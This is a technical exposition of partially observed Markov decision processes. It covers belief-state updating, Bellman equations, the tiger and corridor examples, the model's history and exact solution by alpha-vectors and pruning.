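# Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes: Optimal Decisions under Noisy Observation, Alone and against Rivals

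## A decision maker who sees the state only through noisy signals

A partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of one decision maker who acts repeatedly in a world whose state is hidden. At each step the decision maker chooses an action, receives a reward or penalty, and gets evidence about the state that may be misleading. The problem is to find the rule for choosing actions that has the highest expected total reward. Operations researchers have used the model to decide when to overhaul a machine whose wear they cannot see, and computer scientists have used it to steer robots that may mistake one corridor for another. It is also the simplest member of a family of models that can include several decision makers, with different information and perhaps opposed interests, acting in the same hidden world.

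### Markov decision processes

The POMDP extends a simpler model, the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the decision maker sees everything that matters. Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, relays an analogy for the two models. An MDP is like a frog jumping between lily pads. In a POMDP, fog covers the pond, so the frog is no longer sure which pad it is on but can collect some information before it jumps.

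Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, build an MDP from four parts:

- a finite set $S$ of states, where a state is the set of facts about the world that determine rewards and what happens next;
- a finite set $A$ of actions;
- transition probabilities $T(s,a,s')$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- rewards $R(s,a)$, the expected immediate reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$.

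The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. Someone who knows the present state gains nothing from also knowing how the world got there.

The horizon is the number of decisions that remain. With a finite horizon, the decision maker can maximise the expected sum of rewards. With an infinite horizon, that sum may have no limit, so the decision maker usually multiplies each reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, once for each period of delay. A reward $r$ that arrives $t$ periods from now then counts as $\gamma^t r$. The expected discounted sum also equals the expected undiscounted reward from a process that stops after each step with probability $1-\gamma$. A discount factor of 0.95 therefore corresponds to a process that lasts 20 steps on average.

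A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. In an MDP with a finite horizon, the situation is the state and the number of decisions left, because the best action on the last step may differ from the best action when many steps remain. With an infinite horizon and discounting, the situation is just the state. The expected time remaining never changes, so the same rule can be used at every step.

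The value $V(s)$ of a state is the highest expected total reward obtainable from it. In the discounted infinite case it satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V(s)=\max_{a\in A}\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'\in S}T(s,a,s')\,V(s')\Big]$$

In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state, under the action that makes this sum largest. An action with a low immediate reward can therefore be the best one if it leads to good states. Once the values are known, the optimal policy takes the action that attains the maximum in each state.

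Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a monograph that translates between game theory and reinforcement learning, gives an example small enough to solve by hand. A walker stands in a corridor of three cells. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the walker in place. Entering the right-hand cell pays 1, after which nothing more happens, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. From the middle cell the best action is to step right, so

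$$V(\text{middle})=0.8\times 1+0.2\times 0.9\times V(\text{middle}),$$

which gives $0.8/0.82$, or about 0.976. The unknown stands on both sides because a failed step returns the walker to the same problem one period later. From the left-hand cell the same reasoning gives about 0.857.

For larger problems a computer can work backwards. It finds the best action with one decision left, uses those values to find the best action with two left, and so on:

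$$V_t(s)=\max_{a\in A}\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'\in S}T(s,a,s')\,V_{t-1}(s')\Big]$$

When $\gamma$ is below 1, these values converge to the infinite-horizon values. If two successive rounds differ by less than $\varepsilon$ in every state, the decision maker can stop and act on the latest values, losing at most $2\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ compared with the optimum. Each round needs only one pass through a finite list of states, so MDPs of moderate size are easy to solve.

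### Adding signals

A POMDP has all the parts of an MDP, but the decision maker does not see the state directly. It adds a finite set $\Omega$ of signals, called "observations" in much of the literature, and signal probabilities $O(s',a,o)$, the probability of receiving signal $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The decision maker also starts with a probability distribution over the initial state. An MDP is the special case in which the signal always identifies the state.

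The decision maker knows every number in the model, such as how likely the machine is to wear out and how often the inspection is wrong, but not the current state. Monahan distinguishes this from work on Bayesian control, where the decision maker may also have to learn the transition probabilities. The order of events matters less. Some versions put the signal before the move, or let it depend on the previous state, but one can convert them into the form above, if necessary by enlarging the set of states. A reward that the decision maker can see is evidence about the state, so a careful modeller includes it in the signal.

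Most actions both change the world and gather information, as Kaelbling and colleagues point out. The definition of a POMDP does not separate the two roles. A robot that stops to ask for directions gains information but loses time, and a robot that drives on and crashes learns that the corridor is a dead end. Choosing an action optimally requires weighing its immediate reward, its effect on the state and the value of the information it reveals in a single calculation.

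### The tiger problem

The standard small example, with numbers from Kaelbling and colleagues, has two states, three actions and two signals. A decision maker faces two closed doors. A tiger is behind one and a large reward is behind the other, with both arrangements equally likely at the start. The decision maker can open the left door, open the right door, or listen.

| Action | Reward if the tiger is on the left | Reward if the tiger is on the right | What follows |
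|---|---|---|---|
| Listen | −1 | −1 | The tiger stays put; the sound comes from its true side with probability 0.85 |
| Open left door | −100 | +10 | The problem resets; the sound is pure noise |
| Open right door | +10 | −100 | The problem resets; the sound is pure noise |

A reset places the tiger behind either door with probability one half, whatever happened before, so earlier observations give no information about its new position. The two sounds are equally likely in both states after a door is opened, so the decision maker must listen again to get any useful evidence, which reduces the reward by another 1.

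Opening a door at random yields $(10-100)/2=-45$ on average. A decision maker who listens once and then opens the door away from the sound is right with probability 0.85. The expected reward rises to $0.85\times 10-0.15\times 100=-6.5$, which is still negative even before subtracting the penalty for listening. The problem is to decide how much listening is worth that penalty.

### Why the latest signal is not enough

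The simplest way to handle hidden states is to treat the most recent signal as if it were the state and assign an action to each signal. Many corridors in an office building look alike, and a robot using this method would do the same thing in all of them.

The tiger problem has only nine such rules, since each of the two sounds can trigger any of the three actions, and all nine lose money. Four of them open a door whichever sound comes. The sound after an opening is noise, so these rules guess blindly and lose 45 a step on average. Four more open one particular door after one of the sounds and listen after the other. Such a rule always opens the same door, and does so eventually wherever the tiger is. The tiger is therefore behind that door half the time, so each opening again loses 45 on average, and each listen loses another 1. The last rule always listens. It loses 1 a step, which makes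 it the best of the nine over a long run. A decision maker who keeps a tally of the sounds can make money on average.

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan showed in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994) that the loss from forgetting has no upper limit. Their example has two states, two actions and a single signal, so the signal carries no information. In each state one action moves to the other state and gives a reward of $R$, while the other action stays put and gives $-R$, and the actions swap roles between the two states. Someone who saw the state would get $R$ at every step, for a discounted total of $R/(1-\gamma)$. Someone who must react to the signal alone, and always in the same way, can at best get $R$ once and then $-R$ at every later step. The difference is $2\gamma R/(1-\gamma)$, which grows without limit as $R$ grows.

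Tossing a coin at each step does better, with an expected total of zero because the gains and losses cancel. Alternating between the two actions does better still, because at worst only the first step fails. With $R=1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the totals are 10 for someone who sees the state, at best −8 for the fixed reaction, 0 for the coin and at least 8 for alternation. To alternate, the decision maker needs to remember only its own last action, not any signals. This is why the history, the full record on which a policy may draw, contains past actions as well as past signals.

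This extreme example was built to show the worst case. In other problems a rule without memory may do tolerably well, and Singh and colleagues went on to argue for learning randomised rules without memory, because estimating the hidden state takes a lot of computation and usually requires strong assumptions, such as knowing in advance how many states there are. But a decision maker who wants the optimum cannot in general ignore the past.

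Keeping the full history is impractical because the number of possible histories grows exponentially. With $|A|$ actions and $|\Omega|$ signals, there are $(|A|\,|\Omega|)^t$ possible histories after $t$ steps. The tiger problem, about as small as a POMDP can be, has 6 histories after one step, 36 after two and more than 60 million after ten. The most general policy assigns an action to every history, and over an infinite horizon there are infinitely many. A Bellman equation written over histories would have to cover this growing set instead of the short, fixed list of states in an MDP. The standard remedy is to replace the history with a probability distribution over the states, called the belief state.

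### Where the model came from

Some of these problems were studied before the model was formulated. Monahan counts Abraham Wald's work on sequential sampling, in which an inspector decides after each item whether to draw another, as a special kind of POMDP. He credits Drake's *Observation of a Markov process through a noisy channel* (1962), a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the first explicit POMDP. Drake's advisor, Ronald Howard, had proved in his 1960 book on MDPs that when the horizon is infinite and rewards are discounted, a single unchanging policy is optimal from every starting state. Åström, in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965), and Masanao Aoki, at about the same time, came to the same problem from control theory.

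These early formulations left open how to compute an optimal policy. Smallwood and Sondik (1973), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, gave an algorithm for problems with a finite number of remaining decisions and illustrated it with a machine-maintenance problem. Five years later, Sondik treated the discounted infinite case in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon*. Monahan's survey lists applications to timing internal audits, choosing what to teach a student next, searching for a moving object and designing questionnaires for people who may not answer truthfully. Many of the original papers did not describe these problems as POMDPs.

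All this work belonged to operations research and control. Planning programs in artificial intelligence mostly assumed a known starting state and actions with certain effects, so a plan could be a simple sequence of steps. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman (1994) brought the POMDP to AI researchers in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, where they found the existing algorithms highly inefficient and offered a faster one. In a 1998 article, they restated the operations-research theory at length and compared it with the planning methods of the time. The model is still used across these fields, and a Cambridge University Press textbook, *Partially observed Markov decision processes* (2025), is in its second edition.

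### Other players and the single-agent benchmark

When other decision makers enter, the vocabulary of game theory comes with them. A strategy is a policy under another name: a complete plan that gives a player's action in every situation the player may face. A mixed strategy chooses among such plans at random, with fixed probabilities. A best response is a strategy that maximises a player's expected reward against given strategies of the others, and an equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a set of strategies, one per player, each a best response to the rest, so that nobody gains by changing alone. In a zero-sum game between two players, whatever one wins the other loses. Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum, and its only equilibrium is mixed: both players choose each option with probability one third, because an opponent can exploit any other pattern. A lone decision maker with a full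 memory never needs to randomise in this way. The expected reward of a random choice is an average over the actions it may select, and an average cannot exceed the best of them. (The coin helped in the two-state example only because the decision maker had no memory.)

The general model for several players is the partially observable stochastic game. *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues, 2004) defines it as a game in which each player has their own actions, signals and reward function. All players act at the same time, and their actions together determine the probabilities of the next state and of each player's signals. With only one player, the definition reduces to that of a POMDP.

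The POMDP serves as the single-agent benchmark because, for one decision maker, a given starting distribution has one optimal value, and there is a method that in principle finds or approximates it. Results about several players can be compared with this case by asking whether a player can still replace the history with a distribution over states, whether some form of the Bellman equation still holds, and how much more computation is needed to find a solution. As a routine check, Garrido-Merchán reduces each class of game to one player to see whether the result is the familiar single-agent model.

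The benchmark does not predict what a player in a game will earn, because rivals may push the player's reward below the lone optimum and partners may raise it above. A game can also have several equilibria with different rewards, and Bernstein and colleagues note that choosing among them takes reasoning beyond the definition of equilibrium.

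## The belief state and why it is enough for one agent

The belief state $b$ gives each state $s$ the probability $b(s)$ that the world is now in it, given all past actions and signals. In the tiger problem, it is one number, the probability that the tiger is on the left. In this and every other POMDP, a decision maker who keeps the belief state up to date can discard the record of past actions and signals without losing any expected reward.

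### Updating the belief

Suppose a decision maker with belief $b$ takes action $a$ and receives signal $o$. The update begins with a prediction that ignores the signal. The world may have arrived in state $s'$ from any earlier state $s$, so the prediction adds up all the routes:

$$\hat b(s')=\sum_{s\in S}T(s,a,s')\,b(s)$$

The next step is to weight each state by the likelihood of the signal, which means multiplying $\hat b(s')$ by $O(s',a,o)$. States that seldom produce this signal lose ground to states that often do. The products usually add up to less than 1. Their sum is the overall probability of receiving the signal,

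$$\Pr(o\mid b,a)=\sum_{s'\in S}O(s',a,o)\,\hat b(s'),$$

and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1 again. The new belief, written $b^{a,o}$, is therefore

$$b^{a,o}(s')=\frac{O(s',a,o)\,\hat b(s')}{\Pr(o\mid b,a)}.$$

This is Bayes' rule with the prediction as the prior, and the repeated calculation is called a Bayes filter. Díaz-Infante Velasco, García Gómez and Minjárez-Sosa (2026), in *Recursive Filtering and Stochastic Control under Finite Partition-Based Observations*, describe it as a prediction followed by a correction. They note that an action can affect both steps, because it moves the state and may also change how informative the next signal is.

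In the tiger problem, listening leaves the tiger where it is, so the prediction equals the old belief. If the belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.5 and the sound comes from the left, the new belief is

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.85}{0.5\times 0.85+0.5\times 0.15}=\frac{0.425}{0.5}=0.85.$$

A second sound from the left raises the belief to $0.85^2/(0.85^2+0.15^2)$, or about 0.970. If the second sound comes from the right, the belief returns to 0.5. Each sound from the left multiplies the odds by $0.85/0.15$ and each sound from the right divides them by the same amount, so the belief depends only on the difference between the two counts. Opening a door resets the belief to 0.5.

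The four-cell corridor of Kaelbling and colleagues shows how the prediction step changes the belief. The cells run from west to east, and the third is the goal. The robot can recognise the goal when it is there, but the other three cells look identical. A step east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and if the robot hits an end wall, it stays put. The robot starts in one of the three ordinary cells with equal probability, steps east and does not see the goal.

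| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 (goal) | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Prediction after a step east | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| Weighted by "no goal seen" | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0 | 0.300 |
| New belief | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| Belief after another step east, again with no goal | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

The probability concentrates in cell 4 because a robot that keeps stepping east without seeing the goal most likely started beyond it. Some doubt always remains, since any step may have gone the wrong way. In *Partial Observability*, Sutton and Barto run the same example with steps that never fail, and the belief becomes certain after two steps.

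A prediction can be informative even when the signals carry no information. In the two-state example of Singh and colleagues, where both states give the same signal, one action leads to state 2 from either state. A decision maker who begins with even odds and takes this action then knows that the world is in state 2. From then on, alternating between the actions earns the full reward at every step, which is why remembering one's own last action was enough in that example.

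A belief can become less certain over time. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, describes a robot in a circular corridor of 26 positions with three identical doors. It moves forward three, four or five positions at a time, and its door sensor is right 90% of the time. After one move and a reading of "door", the robot is probably at a door but cannot tell which. After another move and another "door", the spacing of the doors mostly reveals which one it is at. After the next move the sensor reads "corridor", which fits most positions, and the belief spreads out again.

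### Why the rest of the history can go

*Dynamic Programming*, a set of MIT lecture slides, calls a function of the history a sufficient statistic for control if a decision maker can find an optimal action from its value alone. The complete history trivially qualifies. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) makes the general point that every random process is Markov if its whole past counts as its state, but this compresses nothing. The belief also qualifies, and it stays the same size as the history grows.

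The proof below follows *Introduction*, the opening chapter on POMDPs in a set of online lecture notes. It shows that the belief determines both the expected immediate reward of each action and the probabilities of the next belief.

For the reward, take any history $h$ and let $b$ be its belief. The probability of state $s$ given $h$ is $b(s)$ by definition, and the reward depends only on the state and the action. The expected reward of action $a$ is therefore

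$$\rho(b,a)=\sum_{s\in S}b(s)\,R(s,a),$$

and two histories with the same belief give the same number.

The belief also determines, for each action, which beliefs can come next and how likely each one is. Under the Markov assumption, the new state depends on the past only through the present state and action, and the signal depends only on the new state and the action. The probability of signal $o$ after history $h$ and action $a$ therefore depends on $h$ only through the belief $b$, so we can write it as $\Pr(o\mid b,a)$. The update rule then gives the next belief from $b$, $a$ and $o$.

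It remains to show that the highest expected total reward depends on the history only through the belief. With one decision left, that reward is the largest $\rho(b,a)$, so the claim holds. Suppose it holds with $t-1$ decisions left. With $t$ left, the value of taking action $a$ after history $h$ and acting optimally from then on is

$$\rho(b,a)+\gamma\sum_{o\in\Omega}\Pr(o\mid b,a)\,V_{t-1}(b^{a,o}).$$

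Every term depends only on $b$ and $a$, so the best action and the value depend only on $b$. The claim therefore holds for every finite horizon. With discounting, the finite-horizon values converge to the infinite-horizon values, so the claim also holds for the infinite horizon.

In the tiger problem, someone who has heard left, right, left and someone who has heard left once both assign probability 0.85 to the tiger being on the left, because the right cancels out one of the lefts. Their prospects are identical, so an action that is best for one is best for the other.

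Monahan credits Striebel with proving that the belief state is sufficient for a wide class of control problems. Mahajan, in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, traces the belief-state method to Stratonovich in 1960 and to Åström. *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (2025) presents the same reduction to belief states for problems with continuous states, where it holds for finite horizons and a large class of discounted problems.

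### Why the policy drops out

A policy influences which histories occur. A cautious decision maker, for example, listens more often than a reckless one. But once the actions are given, the belief is the same under every policy that could have chosen them, so someone reading the record can compute the belief without knowing which policy produced it.

To see this, write $s_0$ for the starting state, $b_0$ for its distribution and $\pi(a_k\mid h_{k-1})$ for the probability that the policy picks action $a_k$ after the history $h_{k-1}$. The joint probability of a sequence of states together with the recorded actions and signals is

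$$b_0(s_0)\prod_{k=1}^{t}\pi(a_k\mid h_{k-1})\,T(s_{k-1},a_k,s_k)\,O(s_k,a_k,o_k).$$

The belief in a state is the sum of these products over all state sequences that end in that state, divided by the sum over all state sequences. The policy's factors depend only on the recorded actions and signals, so they are the same for every state sequence and cancel. This leaves only the starting distribution, the transition probabilities and the signal probabilities.

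After two sounds from the left, a person who decided to listen twice by careful calculation and a person who decided by flipping a coin should both hold a belief of 0.970. The belief depends on which actions were taken, because actions move the state and affect the signals, but not on why they were taken.

The method relies on the belief not depending on the policy. A Bellman equation compares the available actions at a fixed belief. If the belief depended on the policy, changing the policy would change the beliefs at which actions are compared, and the analyst could not evaluate the future without first settling how the decision maker had behaved in the past.

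### An MDP whose states are beliefs

With these results one can build an ordinary MDP out of the POMDP. Its states are all the probability distributions over $S$, and its actions are the original ones. Its reward is $\rho(b,a)$. From belief $b$, action $a$ leads to belief $b'$ with probability

$$\tau(b,a,b')=\sum_{o\,:\,b^{a,o}=b'}\Pr(o\mid b,a),$$

where the sum allows for several signals that lead to the same belief. The decision maker always knows its own belief, so nothing in this MDP is hidden. Its Bellman equation is

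$$V(b)=\max_{a\in A}\Big[\rho(b,a)+\gamma\sum_{o\in\Omega}\Pr(o\mid b,a)\,V(b^{a,o})\Big].$$

A policy that is optimal here, together with the update rule, is optimal in the original POMDP.

For the tiger problem, let $p$ be the probability that the tiger is on the left and $q=0.15+0.7p$ the probability that the next sound comes from the left. Then

$$V(p)=\max\begin{cases}-1+\gamma\Big[q\,V\Big(\dfrac{0.85p}{q}\Big)+(1-q)\,V\Big(\dfrac{0.15p}{1-q}\Big)\Big] & \text{(listen)}\\[6pt] 110p-100+\gamma V(0.5) & \text{(open right)}\\[2pt] 10-110p+\gamma V(0.5) & \text{(open left)}\end{cases}$$

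If the model is correct, $\rho(b,a)$ is the true expected reward, because the update rule gives the true probabilities of the states. Kaelbling and colleagues acknowledge that this reward looks odd, as though the decision maker earned something merely by believing it was in a good state, but the decision maker can't choose its belief. Nor can it expect observations to make its belief more favorable on average. At a belief of 0.85, listening raises the belief to 0.970 with probability 0.745 and lowers it to 0.5 with probability 0.255, so the average is still 0.85.

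### Best guesses and the value of information

A simpler summary would be the most probable state, which the decision maker would treat as certain. In the tiger problem, someone who knew where the tiger was would have no reason to listen, so a decision maker that treats a guess as knowledge never listens either. It opens a door at every step, always at a belief of 0.5, and so does no better than blind guessing. Even if it had to listen first, its guess would be the same, "left", after one sound from the left as after two. But opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of −6.5 after one sound, when the belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.85, and about +6.7 after two, when that belief is 0.970.

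An average position can be just as misleading. Kaelbling and colleagues imagine a robot that is almost certain it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with a small chance that it is on the fifth. Summarising this belief by a centre and a spread, as the Kalman filter used for tracking does, would place the robot between the fourth and seventh floors, where it almost certainly is not.

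Some special problems do allow a shorter summary. *Introduction* lists several:

- When the state follows linear equations with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise and the costs are quadratic, the mean of the belief is enough.
- For a machine whose condition an inspection reveals exactly, the condition after the last inspection and the time since then are enough.
- If the decision maker sees the state exactly but with a delay, the latest state seen and the actions taken since are enough.

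These are shorthand for the belief, because in each case anyone who has the short summary can work out the whole distribution.

The Bellman equation over beliefs also accounts for the value of gathering information. Suppose the listener in the tiger problem has a belief of 0.85 and two decisions left, without discounting. Opening the right-hand door now yields −6.5 on average and resets the problem, after which the best last action is to listen, for a total of −7.5. Listening now yields −1. It then leads with probability 0.745 to a belief of 0.970, where opening the door yields about 6.7 on average, and with probability 0.255 back to 0.5, where the best last action yields −1. The total for listening first is about 3.7. Information is valuable because it leads to beliefs from which the decision maker can do better. The second term of the equation already counts this value, so no separate bonus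 for gathering information is needed.

MIT gives another example, a site that holds a treasure with probability $p$. A search costs $C$ and, if the treasure is there, finds it with probability $\beta$. A failed search is evidence that the site is empty, and lowers the probability to

$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta)+1-p}.$$

The optimal rule is to search as long as $p\beta$ times the treasure's value is at least $C$. For a treasure worth 10, a cost of 2 and $p=\beta=0.5$, the first search is worth making because its expected return is 2.5. If it fails, $p$ falls to one third, another search would return only about 1.7 on average, and the searcher should give up. Looking one step ahead is enough here because a failed search can only lower $p$. It is not enough in the tiger problem, where listening reduces the immediate reward and its benefit comes only later.

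### What the argument assumes

The update uses the transition and signal probabilities, so the decision maker has to know them. Spaan notes that this limits the method to cases where a model is available. Errors in the model make the belief wrong too. If the listener's hearing is right only 65% of the time but the listener believes it is right 85% of the time, two sounds from the left produce a belief of 0.970 when the true probability is about 0.775. Opening the right-hand door then appears to have an expected gain of 6.7 but has an expected loss of 14.7.

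The history must also include everything the decision maker sees, which is why *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) puts past costs in it. In the tiger problem, leaving out the rewards does no harm because the reward for opening a door shows only where the tiger was before it moved.

Backward reasoning also assumes perfect memory. It computes the current value by averaging over what the decision maker may know one step later, which works only if nothing known now is forgotten by then. Storing the belief instead of the history is safe because the belief keeps everything relevant. *Designer's Approach*, a later chapter of the same lecture notes, considers a decision maker who sees only the latest signal and remembers nothing, so the usual method fails. The chapter recovers a form of dynamic programming by taking the view of a designer who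 chooses all the rules in advance. The designer sees no signals, tracks the probabilities of states and signals that the rules so far would produce, and at each step picks a rule that assigns an action to every possible signal. The best rules may then change from step to step even with an infinite horizon. In the two-state example, alternating by the clock is one such solution.

Finally, the belief state is enough only if no one else's private knowledge affects what happens next. Garrido-Merchán calls the single-agent case the easy one because no one else is acting on private information. When another player is, a distribution over the states is no longer enough, because the future also depends on what that player has seen.

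### Unknown probabilities as hidden states

A POMDP requires known probabilities, but if the decision maker is unsure of some number in the model, that number can become part of the hidden state. The new state is a pair $(s,\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the unknown parameter. The parameter never changes, $s$ moves according to the probabilities that $\theta$ implies, and the starting belief covers both. Monahan kept such learning problems apart from POMDPs, but this construction turns them into POMDPs. Garrido-Merchán describes the Bayes-adaptive MDP, an MDP with unknown parameters and a prior over them, as an instance of this construction.

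Suppose the tiger's listener has either good hearing, right 85% of the time, or poor hearing, right 65% of the time, and considers the two equally likely. There are now four hidden states, one for each combination of the tiger's side and the quality of the hearing. The same update gives:

| Sounds so far | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Probability of good hearing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 |
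| Left, left | 0.888 | 0.578 |
| Left, right | 0.500 | 0.359 |

Two sounds from the left no longer justify opening the right-hand door, which would lose about 2.4 on average. Contradictory sounds give no evidence about where the tiger is, but they do suggest that the listener's hearing is poor. The difference between the two counts is therefore no longer a sufficient statistic, although the belief over all four states is. What the listener learns about the hearing still applies after a door opens and the tiger moves. Listening now also improves decisions at later doors, and the Bellman equation includes this benefit.

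The decision maker still needs a prior over the parameter and a correct description of how the system would behave under each possible value. The construction also makes the problem larger. An unknown probability can usually take any value between 0 and 1, in which case even the set of hidden states is infinite.

### What the reduction buys and what it costs

The main gain is that everything known about MDPs applies. According to *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*, no new principle of dynamic programming is needed, because the usual backward argument works unchanged with beliefs in place of states. With an infinite horizon and discounting, a single rule from beliefs to actions is optimal at every step. The decision maker also needs a fixed amount of memory, because a belief over $|S|$ states takes $|S|-1$ numbers however long the process has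 run. In the tiger problem, about 60 million histories are possible after ten steps, but from a starting belief of 0.5 they lead to 21 different beliefs, one for each possible difference between the number of sounds heard from the left and from the right since a door was last opened. Most problems have less regular structure, and the number of beliefs that can arise may grow almost as fast as the number of histories.

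Planning over beliefs replaces a finite set of states with a continuum. In the two-state tiger problem, the belief can be any number between 0 and 1, and in the four-cell corridor, the possible beliefs fill a three-dimensional region. The standard method for an MDP goes through every state in each round, which is impossible with infinitely many beliefs. Rounding every probability to the nearest hundredth would make the list finite, with 101 beliefs for two states and 176,851 for four, but for ten states it would have more than four trillion entries. Even a decision maker who already has an optimal policy must update the belief at every step, which Sinha and Mahajan (2024) count among the practical limitations of the approach.

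Smallwood and Sondik proved that, for a finite horizon, the value function is convex and made up of finitely many linear pieces. A computer can therefore store it as a finite list of vectors and solve the problem exactly without visiting every belief.

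## Computing an exactly optimal policy

Although there are infinitely many beliefs, a decision maker with a fixed number of decisions left has only finitely many plans. Exact methods therefore compare plans instead of beliefs. This works because a plan's value at every belief can be computed from a short list of numbers.

### Conditional plans and alpha-vectors

A conditional plan, which Kaelbling and colleagues call a policy tree, consists of a first action and, for each signal that may follow, a plan for the remaining steps. In the tiger problem with two decisions left, one such plan is to listen, then open the right-hand door if the sound came from the left and listen again if it came from the right. Someone carrying out a plan only follows the branch that matches each signal and does not need to update a belief.

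Suppose for a moment that the starting state is known to be $s$. Let plan $p$ begin with action $a$ and continue with plan $p_o$ after signal $o$. Its expected total reward is

$$\alpha_p(s)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'\in S}T(s,a,s')\sum_{o\in\Omega}O(s',a,o)\,\alpha_{p_o}(s'),$$

and with one decision left it is just $R(s,a)$. The list of these numbers, one per state, is the plan's alpha-vector. A decision maker who does not know the state averages them, so the plan's value at belief $b$ is $\sum_s b(s)\,\alpha_p(s)$.

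Without discounting, the plan above has an expected value of $-1+0.85\times 10-0.15\times 1=7.35$ if the tiger is on the left and $-1-0.15\times 100-0.85\times 1=-16.85$ if it is on the right. From here on, $b$ in the tiger problem is the probability that the tiger is on the left. The plan's expected value is then $7.35b-16.85(1-b)$, which is linear in $b$.

### The shape of the value function

With $t$ decisions left, everything a decision maker could do amounts to following one of these plans or choosing among them at random, and randomising cannot beat the best plan. The value function is therefore

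$$V_t(b)=\max_{p}\sum_{s\in S}b(s)\,\alpha_p(s).$$

There are finitely many plans because there are finitely many actions and signals. Each plan's expected value is a linear function of the belief, so the maximum over plans consists of finitely many linear pieces.

It is also convex, which means that its value at a mixture of two beliefs is never above the same mixture of their values. To see why, let $b=\lambda b_1+(1-\lambda)b_2$ with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and let $p$ be the best plan at $b$. Its value at $b$ is $\lambda$ times its value at $b_1$ plus $1-\lambda$ times its value at $b_2$. At each of those two beliefs the best plan is at least as good as $p$, so

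$$V_t(b)\le\lambda V_t(b_1)+(1-\lambda)V_t(b_2).$$

This is the result that Smallwood and Sondik proved for any finite horizon.

The tiger problem with one decision left has three plans, one per action, and

$$V_1(b)=\max(-1,\;10-110b,\;110b-100).$$

The terms are the values of listening, opening the left-hand door and opening the right-hand door. The lines cross at 0.10 and 0.90, so the decision maker opens a door only when $b$ is below 0.10 or above 0.90. The graph is high at both ends and flat in the middle. Kaelbling and colleagues explain this shape by noting that a decision maker who is nearly sure of the state can choose an action that suits that state, while an uncertain one has to compromise.

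### Building longer plans from shorter ones

The number of plans grows very fast with the number of steps. The tiger problem has 3 plans for one step, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and more than 14 million for four. Most plans are not the best at any belief, and a computer can avoid generating nearly all of these.

Suppose it already has $\mathcal V_{t-1}$, the set of alpha-vectors of the useful plans for $t-1$ steps, where a plan is useful if it is needed to give the maximum at some belief. A plan for $t$ steps never needs a continuation from outside this set. Whatever belief the first signal leads to, some useful plan does at least as well there. So the computer takes each action $a$ in turn, assigns a vector $\alpha_o$ from $\mathcal V_{t-1}$ to each signal $o$ in every possible way, and forms

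$$\alpha(s)=R(s,a)+\sum_{o\in\Omega}\Big[\gamma\sum_{s'\in S}T(s,a,s')\,O(s',a,o)\,\alpha_o(s')\Big].$$

This step, called a backup, is the Bellman equation for beliefs carried out on vectors. The belief update divides by the probability of the signal and the Bellman equation multiplies by it, so the probability cancels and each term stays linear in the belief.

There are $|A|$ choices of action and $|\mathcal V_{t-1}|$ choices of continuation for each signal, which makes $|A|\,|\mathcal V_{t-1}|^{|\Omega|}$ candidates. For the tiger problem with two decisions left, that is $3\times 3^2=27$. Five are enough to give the maximum everywhere:

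| Belief that the tiger is on the left | Plan for two steps | Value if it is on the left | Value if it is on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.02 | Listen, then open left whatever the sound | −101 | 9 |
| 0.02 to 0.39 | Listen; open left after a sound from the right, otherwise listen | −16.85 | 7.35 |
| 0.39 to 0.61 | Listen twice | −2 | −2 |
| 0.61 to 0.98 | Listen; open right after a sound from the left, otherwise listen | 7.35 | −16.85 |
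| 0.98 to 1 | Listen, then open right whatever the sound | 9 | −101 |

Every plan in the table starts by listening. Kaelbling and colleagues find this surprising and explain that if the agent opened a door first, it could do nothing better on the last step than listen. In the two outer regions, though, the order makes no difference. Opening the left-hand door and then listening has the same alpha-vector, (−101, 9), as listening and then opening that door. With any discount factor below 1, opening first is strictly better in these regions, because the likely gain comes sooner and the penalty for listening comes later.

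With three decisions left, the decision maker can again always listen first without loss, but this is no longer true with four. Opening a door then leaves three decisions for the new tiger, which is enough to listen twice and open a door if the sounds agree. Those three decisions are worth 2.72 on average, so a decision maker who is sure where the tiger is should open a door at once.

### Pruning

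Removing useless vectors, a step called pruning, leaves five vectors for two steps, which lead to $3\times 5^2=75$ candidates for three steps instead of 2,187. Some useless vectors are easy to spot, such as the one for listening and then opening the door away from the sound. Its value is −7.5 in both states, which is worse than listening twice in either state.

A vector can also be useless even if no single other vector is better in every state. Suppose one decision is left and listening has a reward of −50 instead of −1, so its vector is (−50, −50). Opening the left-hand door is worse than listening if the tiger is on the left, and opening the right-hand door is worse if the tiger is on the right. But at every belief, opening one of the doors has an expected reward of at least −45, so listening is never best.

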